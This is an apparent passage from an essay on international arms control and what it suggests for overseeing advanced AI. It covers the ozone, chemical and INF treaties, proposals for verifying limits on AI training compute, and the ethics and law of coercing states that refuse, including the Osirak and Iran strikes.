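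The five nuclear-weapon states have been slow to disarm. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, but most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its own. Non-nuclear members have kept most of their commitments for more than half a century without receiving disarmament, one of the main things the five promised them.

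### Letting inspectors into chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers. It was easier for the great powers to accept because they gave up fairly little military advantage. Poison gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, long before the treaty was finished.

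The greater difficulty was that inspectors would have to enter private chemical plants. Rules for "managed access" addressed this by letting the host show inspectors enough to settle their question without showing them everything. When another member demands an inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the treaty.

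American chemical companies helped shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and tried out inspections in their own plants. They then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did by 74 votes to 26. They cared about their reputation, but they also had money at stake. Members were to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members three years after the treaty took effect, and the industry's association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in exports. The threat of losing this trade turned the companies with the most secrets to lose into supporters of inspection. Drug companies had no comparable reason to welcome inspectors under the proposed biological weapons protocol.

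The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all the stocks members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States missed the final deadline by eleven years but destroyed its last chemical weapon in July 2023, under inspection and at great expense.

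That figure includes only what members chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and then used sarin again in 2017. In 2018, a few months after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Russia denied the accusation. Under the treaty, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but no member did so in the first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on grounds of national security. Governments may have found these inspections, the strongest in the treaty, easy to accept partly because they did not expect to face them.

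### Missiles for missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, had no fund and no trade penalties. It depended almost entirely on each side's interest in removing the other's missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun aiming a new missile, the SS-20, at Western Europe. NATO announced in 1979 that it would install American missiles there from 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. Some of these could reach targets in the Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Once the first ones arrived, an agreement was the surest way for Moscow to get them removed.

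The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Gorbachev accepted these terms because he wanted to cut military spending and because Soviet leaders felt more threatened by the American missiles than protected by their own.

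The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspections for decades, and the United States had become wary of letting Soviet inspectors into its own factories. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, both accepted the same exposure. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice, and continuously monitored one of its factories, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Reciprocity did not remove the exposure, but it stopped either side from gaining a one-sided view of the other's forces. It also let each government see for itself that the other's missiles were gone.

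The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and by then neither side had the right to inspect the other. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of such missiles, so A had grown for both members while R had not. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and in August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying them.

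NATO created R in this case by installing new missiles that it could then offer to remove, which is little comfort to outsiders. For four years, Europeans who had no vote in Washington or Moscow lived with both American and Soviet missiles. If the talks had failed, they would have been left in more danger than before.

### Paying states to do their duty

One moral objection to inducements is that if a state has a duty not to endanger people abroad, it should stop without being paid. A man who asks his neighbour for money to stop poisoning the well is an extortionist, and paying him may encourage others to do the same.

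The objection applies mainly to rewards (S). A state that asks a rival to keep the same promise (R), or asks inspectors not to copy trade secrets (E), isn't asking for a reward. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention offered hardly any money for joining, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

North Korea is the hardest case. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. It was still bound by an earlier promise not to build a bomb, so it was being rewarded for something it already owed. Inspectors monitored the freeze for the eight years it lasted. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, a different route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed with the reactors far behind schedule.

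Making such a payment may be right even if it is wrong to demand one. People in Seoul and Tokyo were safer while the plutonium programme was frozen, and they would have gained nothing from a refusal on principle. But the payer has to consider that other governments may make threats of their own if they see one profit from doing so.

Badly designed payments can encourage the harm they are meant to prevent, even without threats. Making a common refrigerant produces HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying it. Barrett cites calculations by the legal scholar Michael Wara that the factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant just to earn credits for destroying the waste. Stopping the emissions directly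 would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

The ozone fund mostly avoided rewarding those who created the danger. It pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, so a factory owner shouldn't profit from having polluted. It won't pay to convert factories built after a cut-off date (July 1995 for those using CFCs), so nobody can build one to get the grant. It can also withhold later instalments from a country that misses its targets.

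### Who should pay

It's also unclear that India and China already owed everything the ozone treaty required of them. According to Pfluger, developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people in the late 1980s but used 88 per cent of its CFCs. Asking an Indian family to give up its first cheap refrigerator to help repair damage done mostly by other people is quite different from asking someone to stop harming their neighbours.

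Shue offers three principles of fairness for such cases. First, those who have gained by imposing burdens on others without their consent should bear extra burdens themselves, at least until they have made up for the advantage they took. Second, when everyone must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Third, everyone should have enough for a decent life when the world has ample resources to provide it.

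Shue concludes from the third principle that people who lack the essentials may have to cooperate, but should not bear even the cost of their own cooperation. Otherwise a rich country would be like a man who asks a starving neighbour to stop looking for food and help fix his leaking roof, without offering the neighbour anything to eat. Shue adds that if the rich deny any general duty to help the poor, they can't claim that the poor have a general duty to help them.

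Rich countries reply that they did not know what CFCs would do, but Shue argues that ignorance is a reason not to punish someone and doesn't release them from responsibility for the damage. This seems right, and ignorance became a weaker excuse after 1974, when two chemists published their warning about the ozone layer. A better objection is that today's citizens should not pay for their grandparents' pollution, but those citizens still benefit from the industries that caused it.

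All three principles required rich countries to pay first to protect the ozone layer. Barrett thinks it would be unfair to use the treaty's threatened trade restrictions to penalise a country that has no interest of its own in solving the problem, as opposed to one that is free-riding on others. Covering a poor country's costs removes much of that unfairness, since joining no longer leaves it worse off.

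The principles can lead to different conclusions as countries change. China still counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol and may draw on its fund, but it is now the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer of the gases that the Kigali Amendment limits. China has a much weaker claim to help than Malawi, and under Shue's second principle it should probably be contributing to the fund.

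The nuclear treaty fares worse than the ozone treaty by these standards. The five recognised powers created most of the danger and include some of the world's richest states, but they kept their weapons while the other members accepted compulsory inspections. Johnson's offer to open civil plants to inspectors made the arrangement a little fairer. Under Shue's first principle, the five would have had to bear the larger burden by giving up their weapons.

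A rich state developing a dangerous technology can't use Shue's principles to demand payment for accepting oversight. It can afford its own precautions, and if any state has imposed a risk on others, it has. It could fairly ask its rivals to accept the same limits and ask inspectors to protect its secrets. A poor country that gives up a useful technology because of a danger created elsewhere also has a claim to money.

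A rich state may refuse oversight even when the terms are fair. If it will agree only in return for payment, outsiders may still be safer if someone pays. Malawi can't be expected to, so other rich states would have to. Barrett found that the hardest part of the ozone bargain was making sure that rich countries paid what they had promised.

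## What oversight of advanced AI might the leading states accept?

The United States and China lead in AI, and neither needs a fund to help it join an agreement. Each would mainly need to know that the other was keeping its promises, which is harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. An inspector can weigh a kilogram of plutonium, which is in only one place, but anyone who has an AI model can copy it and send it abroad. The same model may also write software for one customer and break into a hospital's computers for another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller amounts of computing.

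Training the most capable models still takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Most proposals for overseeing AI therefore start with the hardware, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan started with uranium.

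### A halt run by two governments

Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. Their draft treaty would halt attempts to build it, possibly for decades. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does, and require prior approval for training with more than 10²². The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so the treaty would ban training on a scale that companies have already reached. People could keep using existing models, and exemptions could cover work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

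An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present to approve any training run between the two limits. The company would show them its code and data, but they could not take copies. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspection. Each government would have 120 days to register these clusters, with their locations and serial numbers.

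The number 16 comes from calculating how long training would take. At half their top speed, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This makes it slow to cheat with an undeclared cluster. But if training methods keep improving threefold a year, then two years from now the same chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in 81 days, and four years from now in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could check compliance partly by interviewing them.

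The United States and China would each gain some assurance that the other was not secretly building a superintelligence. China would also find it easier to buy chips, whose sale to China the United States now restricts, because treaty members could normally sell them to each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that the treaty could leak sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets. Chinese leaders might object that everyone would keep their existing models, the best of which are American.

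The vetoes answer the Soviet objection of 1946, because an American-led majority could not outvote China. They may also weaken the treaty. The council acts by consensus and must approve challenge inspections, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies. Other countries would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them. If the halt worked, Malawians would be safer, but Washington and Beijing would decide when to end it.

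The draft may also be going out of date. It controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, and Scher and colleagues warn that this won't be enough once a model can do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors would then also have to watch what people do with models, which is more intrusive. That point may be close, judging by Dario Amodei's September 2026 account of how much AI research work Anthropic's systems were doing.

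### Inspectors on the nuclear model

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that efforts to build superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency could let everyone keep developing AI. Governments could agree, for example, that companies must test whether a large model would help people get weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any serious risk before releasing the model widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one rule that governments might want to verify compliance with.

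*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the nuclear agency's methods as accounting for declared material, site visits, remote monitoring, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. An AI agency could count chips as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods. But while a later count can reveal that plutonium was removed from a store, it can't reveal that a chip was used for forbidden training. Nuclear inspectors can also find uranium particles on surfaces long after the work has ended, and computation leaves no similar trace. Inspectors who visited every few months would therefore also need trustworthy records of what the chips had done between visits.

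The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that did the same would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that most need inspecting. For an agency to cover them, both would have to accept the kind of inspection for their most valuable industry that they have largely avoided for their nuclear weapons.

The leading states would have to reveal where their large data centres were, roughly how the chips were being used and how their tests turned out, but inspectors would not need to approve every experiment. In return, they could go on developing AI, with some evidence that their rival was testing its models too. Other countries would probably have more say than under MIRI's draft. A board like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, which has 35 members and no vetoes, would suit countries such as Peru. It would suit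 Washington much less, since the Trump administration has already rejected centralised control by international bodies.

### Owning it together

Governments could also jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project based on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites from 1964. The United States started with about 61 per cent of Intelsat and later accepted a much smaller share. According to the proposal, most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

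The partners in a joint project would check on the work from inside, and each would get some control and presumably some of the profits. But they would also see far more of the technology than an inspector would, so a joint project suits allies better than rivals. If China stayed out and continued on its own, the partners would still be competing with it, but as a larger group.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave development to companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more corporations would sell shares widely around the world and have stronger internal governance and more protection against expropriation. A government, most likely that of the United States, would set their safety rules. The model allows for international agreements where they are desirable and feasible. Bostrom calls it "basically the status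 quo", or at least a model that the status quo partly resembles, and doesn't claim to be very confident in it. One advantage, according to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, is that it relies on property rights, which are far better tested than any new treaty.

Bostrom's model would probably be the easiest for the American government to accept, because it requires the least. The government would write the rules, and the companies would disclose roughly what they tell other investors. The model answers the claim to a share much better than the complaint about risk, because foreign shareholders would get part of the gains but have little power to reduce the danger. Those shareholders would also mostly be rich. If each of Malawi's roughly 22 million people invested $10 in a company worth $1 trillion, together they would own about 0.02 per cent of it. And when the American government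 barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, owning shares in the company would not have restored anyone's access.

### What inspectors could check

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must both confirm that declared chips did only what their owners say and make sure that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips. The verification methods differ a good deal in how soon they could be ready and how much they would reveal.

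| Method | How ready it is | What the inspected side reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Needs little preparation | Whatever employees disclose |
| Satellites and spying | Already in use | Whatever the other side can find |
| Visits to data centres | Possible now, but needs many inspectors | The site and its chips, and more if inspectors read code |
| Power meters and repeat calculations | Needs research and new equipment | Little, if a sealed computer does the checking |
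| Taps on the links between chips | Needs research and devices both sides have vetted | Potentially a great deal, unless the analysis is sealed |
| Security features inside chips | Two to five years for a version that could resist a capable state | Mainly a record of what the chip did |

Inspectors might use the power meters to check a site without learning its secrets. Suppose a company says it spent a month running an old model. The meters give an estimate of how much computing the site did. A small computer that both sides have vetted then repeats random pieces of the declared work. If the results match and the declared work accounts for all the computing, none of it went to a secret training run, and the foreign inspectors never see the model. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory worked on a similar principle.

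Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has yet built or properly tested much of the equipment required. They expect a state could get around the checks on chips until researchers make substantial progress. The estimate of two to five years for secure chips dates from 2024, and more than a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Each side may also suspect the other of tampering with the computer that does the checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording all traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, though inspectors would still have to work out from the recording whether anyone had broken the rules.

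As a last resort, the owner can switch the chips off while inspectors watch. This reveals no secrets, but the chips can't be used while they are off.

Hidden chips are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but that the data centres it has catalogued hold only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely do better. Still, satellites can reliably find only sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. By the calculation above, a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s could pass MIRI's upper limit in less than three days.

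Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, finding hidden ones will be the first part of an agreement to fail. Inspectors could still track new chips from the factory and guard the declared ones. If they did this well, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. Every year without an agreement therefore adds to the number of chips that somebody could hide.

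### Talk, promises and law

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegates dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any proposed limit as "a trap". Even so, at a meeting in Peru that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

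The American and Chinese governments became more interested in oversight of advanced AI after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 and held it back from the public because hackers might exploit it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. In September they announced what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who says that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

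The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a November speech that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On November 19 Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and the next day Trump announced they would set up "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor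 it. That same week, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

So far this is mostly talk, and neither government has publicly accepted foreign inspectors or limits on training. The talk could still be useful, since a warning channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway program for an attack.

China calls its AI dialogue with the United States an important path to global governance but still wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Besides the UN's scientific panel, which has no power to inspect, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Global Dialogue lets every government speak, including Malawi, which has no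 chance to do so in the talks between Washington and Beijing, but it can't bind any of them. As leaders gathered for the General Assembly that September, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state, called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Two days later, at the Security Council, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that operate without human control.

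On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But the accord has no legal force, and it does not give people abroad a say in choosing the auditor or a right to read the results.

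The clearest binding duties come from the European Union. Its AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, or face large fines. American companies therefore already answer to a body that their government doesn't control, because they want European customers. The ozone treaty used access to markets in a similar way. The Act gives Europeans little power over a model that a company keeps for its own use, and none over a secret government project.

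### Can it be verified, and in time?

Sceptics think no treaty could deter a government that believed superintelligence would let it dominate the world. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control shows why this worry is serious. With the invented numbers used earlier, where a successful secret attempt is worth 100, inspectors must catch 31 per cent of failed attempts to deter cheating. Three independent checks that each catch one attempt in eight would be just enough. If success is worth 200, inspectors must catch 94 per cent of failed attempts. Above 210, even catching every failed attempt is not enough, because the government might succeed before anyone notices.

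One response is to make quick success less likely. If the chance of succeeding unnoticed falls from 20 to 10 per cent, inspectors have to catch only 39 per cent of failures, even when the prize is 200. This is the best argument for gathering chips into declared sites, where other governments would notice if a state took them back. Scher and colleagues considered also dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, so that a cheating state might need a decade to start again. They rejected this partly because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

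Another reply, which Max Tegmark made about the AI race, is that there may be no prize to win. A government convinced of this has much less reason to cheat, and MIRI's treaty depends heavily on governments being convinced. The treaty would be fairly stable if both governments believed superintelligence would kill them, but very fragile if one of them thought its own engineers could keep control. Research on whether people can control such systems might settle that disagreement, but inspections can't.

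There may also be too little time to negotiate an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In May 2026 another expert told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

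As Baker and colleagues argue, governments can move faster after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow the following June and, in August, a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The negotiators were quick partly because they left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. Mythos seems to have had a similar but smaller effect, since an administration that had shown little interest in talks then proposed them. But waiting for a serious accident would mean accepting terrible harm, and an accident involving superintelligence might leave no chance to negotiate afterward.

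An AI agreement could start, like the test ban, with whatever each side can already check. The two governments could tell each other about very large training runs, register their biggest data centres and let the other side's inspectors count the chips. This would reveal much less than MIRI's inspections and would not require either government to stop AI development. It would not catch a small hidden project or make a declared one safe, so outsiders would still bear most of the risk. But it would give both sides practice at inspecting each other while engineers worked on better instruments. If the two governments later decided to halt development, they would also have a record of where the chips were.

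## May other states compel one that refuses?

An agreement binds only the states that join it. A state might reject fair terms and carry on with a project that endangers everybody, and other governments would then have to live with the risk or try to stop the project themselves. They would have a good complaint, but that does not settle who may act on it. The law should make a man remove dynamite from his cellar, for example, but most people would be alarmed if a neighbour broke in to remove it himself.

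### What gives an overseer the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning that it is justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that people have some reason to comply even with rules they dislike. This is a lower standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they waited for a perfectly just inspectorate, they would never have one.

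Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states is not enough to show that an institution has authority. A tyrant can't pass on authority he never had, and a small democracy may join only because staying out would ruin it. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, though not of every one. A body set up to restrain unjust wars does not lose its authority because a democracy fighting such a war objects. Presumably an institution would also keep its authority if the democracy objecting were endangering the world.

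They add four further requirements.

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- Comparative benefit: it must provide something people could not get without it, and no practicable alternative should do much better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and aims.
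- Openness to correction: it must justify its decisions in public and give outsiders the information to challenge its goals, and also to challenge whom it answers to.

The first three are matters of degree, and an institution can sometimes be legitimate despite failing one of them. Openness matters because outsiders can seldom check the rest directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to someone buying a used car, who can assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. An overseer of dangerous technology can't be fully open, because it has to keep the secrets its inspectors learn. But it could still publish how it chooses sites, how its members vote and how often it finds violations.

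### Five states that keep the bomb

The nuclear order does well on comparative benefit, since far fewer countries have the bomb than President Kennedy feared. It does worse on integrity, because the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament and still have their weapons. It may do worst on openness to correction. All five must approve any amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the members that gave up the bomb can't change the terms on which those five keep it.

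In 2017, states without nuclear weapons wrote a treaty that forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use them. Bass notes in *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020) that 122 states endorsed it. The United States, Britain and France boycotted the talks and said they never intended to join. The treaty has not removed any warheads, but it shows that most of the world's governments object to the present division between states with and without nuclear weapons. Almost all of the states that endorsed it also stayed in the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. Buchanan and Keohane think people should treat a flawed but legitimate institution in roughly this way, trying to reform it rather than leaving.

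After India's nuclear tests in 1998, its defence minister, George Fernandes, conceded that the bomb was morally unacceptable but asked why five nations that had it should tell India what weapons to have. Indian critics called the system "nuclear apartheid". Bass replies that a wrong does not become right because somebody else has committed it. Societies rightly restrict flamethrowers and morphine, he argues, and if one household on a street gets a flamethrower, the others need not all buy one. He adds that a country may be less safe with a bomb than without it, and that fairer policies towards poor countries would be a better answer to racism than more warheads.

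These are good replies to a government that wants a bomb, but they give much less support to a nuclear power that wants to enforce the rules. Bass accepts that his standard would also condemn many existing arsenals. A nuclear power may be right that another state shouldn't have nuclear weapons, but its own arsenal leaves it badly placed to take them away.

### From exclusion to bombing

States can put pressure on one that refuses in four main ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

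| Means | Example | A common objection |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Refusing to sell reactors or advanced chips | The state may learn to make its own |
| Sanctions | The UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s | Civilians suffer for their rulers' choices |
| Sabotage | The Stuxnet computer program in Iran | Nobody can judge a secret act |
| Force | Air strikes on nuclear plants | People die, and war may follow |

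Writers on the ethics of war usually set four conditions for using force, which also make sense for the milder measures. A measure should be used only if nothing gentler is likely to work (necessity), its harm would not be excessive compared with the danger it averts (proportionality), someone entitled to decide has decided on it (authority), and it has a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.

Exclusion meets these conditions fairly easily, because a state may normally choose what it sells and to whom, unless it has promised otherwise or the goods are essential, like medicine. Sanctions are harder to justify. The embargo on Iraq caused such hardship that the UN let Saddam Hussein's government sell oil to pay for food. Saddam and his associates profited from the scheme while ordinary Iraqis went without necessities. Buchanan and Keohane report that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the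 scheme, and that more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It apparently killed nobody, which is a strong point in its favour. But it also spread to computers in other countries, and Iran soon replaced the centrifuges.

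Proportionality is a poor safeguard against force when the danger is worldwide, because it would let a government bomb almost anything it sincerely feared. The invented project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone carries 800,000 expected deaths. An air strike that killed 1,000 people and had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping the project would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, so it would easily count as proportionate.

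The calculation changes if the target can retaliate. If the strike also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would add a million expected deaths, more than are expected from the project itself. Small errors in either probability would reverse the conclusion, so the conclusion depends heavily on who makes the estimate.

### What the Security Council can and cannot order

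The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. If the Council decides that something threatens international peace, it can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member, even if the offending state hasn't joined a treaty on the subject. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear tests since 2006, and nothing in the Charter would prevent it from treating a reckless AI project or virus laboratory in the same way.

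The UN Security Council can order a state to stop a dangerous project if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France vetoes the decision. These five are the recognised nuclear powers, and the United States and China lead in AI. The Council could therefore order a country such as Peru to stop, but not the countries most likely to have such a project.

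The political scientist Inis Claude defended the veto by comparing it to a fuse, which is designed to blow before a circuit catches fire. If the Security Council tried to coerce a great power, it might start the kind of war it exists to prevent. This is a convincing reason not to use military force against the United States, but a much weaker reason to let it veto a resolution when the Council is only asking it to publish a risk assessment.

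Negotiators have found a partial way around the veto. Under the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work, any of the other parties could complain that Iran was cheating, and UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though Russia and China denied that the result was valid. A great power would have to accept such a rule before anyone had accused it of a violation.

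### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, claiming that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also asked Israel, which was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its own nuclear plants to international inspectors, but Israel did not do so.

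Many people later judged Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor wise, because Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a more mixed conclusion in 2011. She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam started a secret one. It had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than making plutonium, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

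So the strike probably delayed Iraq's use of the reactor to build a bomb and made it more determined to get one by other means. It also made the work harder to detect. Inspectors and French technicians would have been watching the reactor, whereas inspectors who visited the same site in the 1980s missed the secret programme. A war that Iraq started for other reasons, followed by years of intrusive inspection, finally ended that programme.

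### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. Most of the international lawyers who commented thought the strikes illegal. Mary Ellen O'Connell says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes always violate international law unless the Security Council authorises them. The American government said it was helping an ally defend itself, but ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal* explains that this claim is valid only if Israel's own claim of self-defence is. Iran and the United States had been holding talks in Oman, which makes it hard to argue that only force could have worked.

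Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a much larger war. According to Dialogue Initiatives' *A War Without Rules*, Israel claimed self-defence and the United States said it was pre-empting an imminent threat. In Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law*, Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, called the strikes "clearly illegal". In Sharon's *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* (2026), some experts concede that a strict reading of the Charter favours the critics, but think that a dogmatic approach to the law fails when it protects a tyranny. Their argument concerns how the Iranian government treats people, and it would apply whether or not Iran had any uranium.

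Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Waatea News' *Expert says US was not acting in self-defence* (2025) cites an early American intelligence view that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back "a month or two", while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the intelligence view came within days of the bombing and the Pentagon had an interest in a large number.

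Outsiders also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. As of November 2026, Iran had not said what had happened to the uranium or let inspectors into any bombed site. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know exactly where a newer plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had been due to visit that plant when the bombing began, but Iran cancelled the visit, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*.

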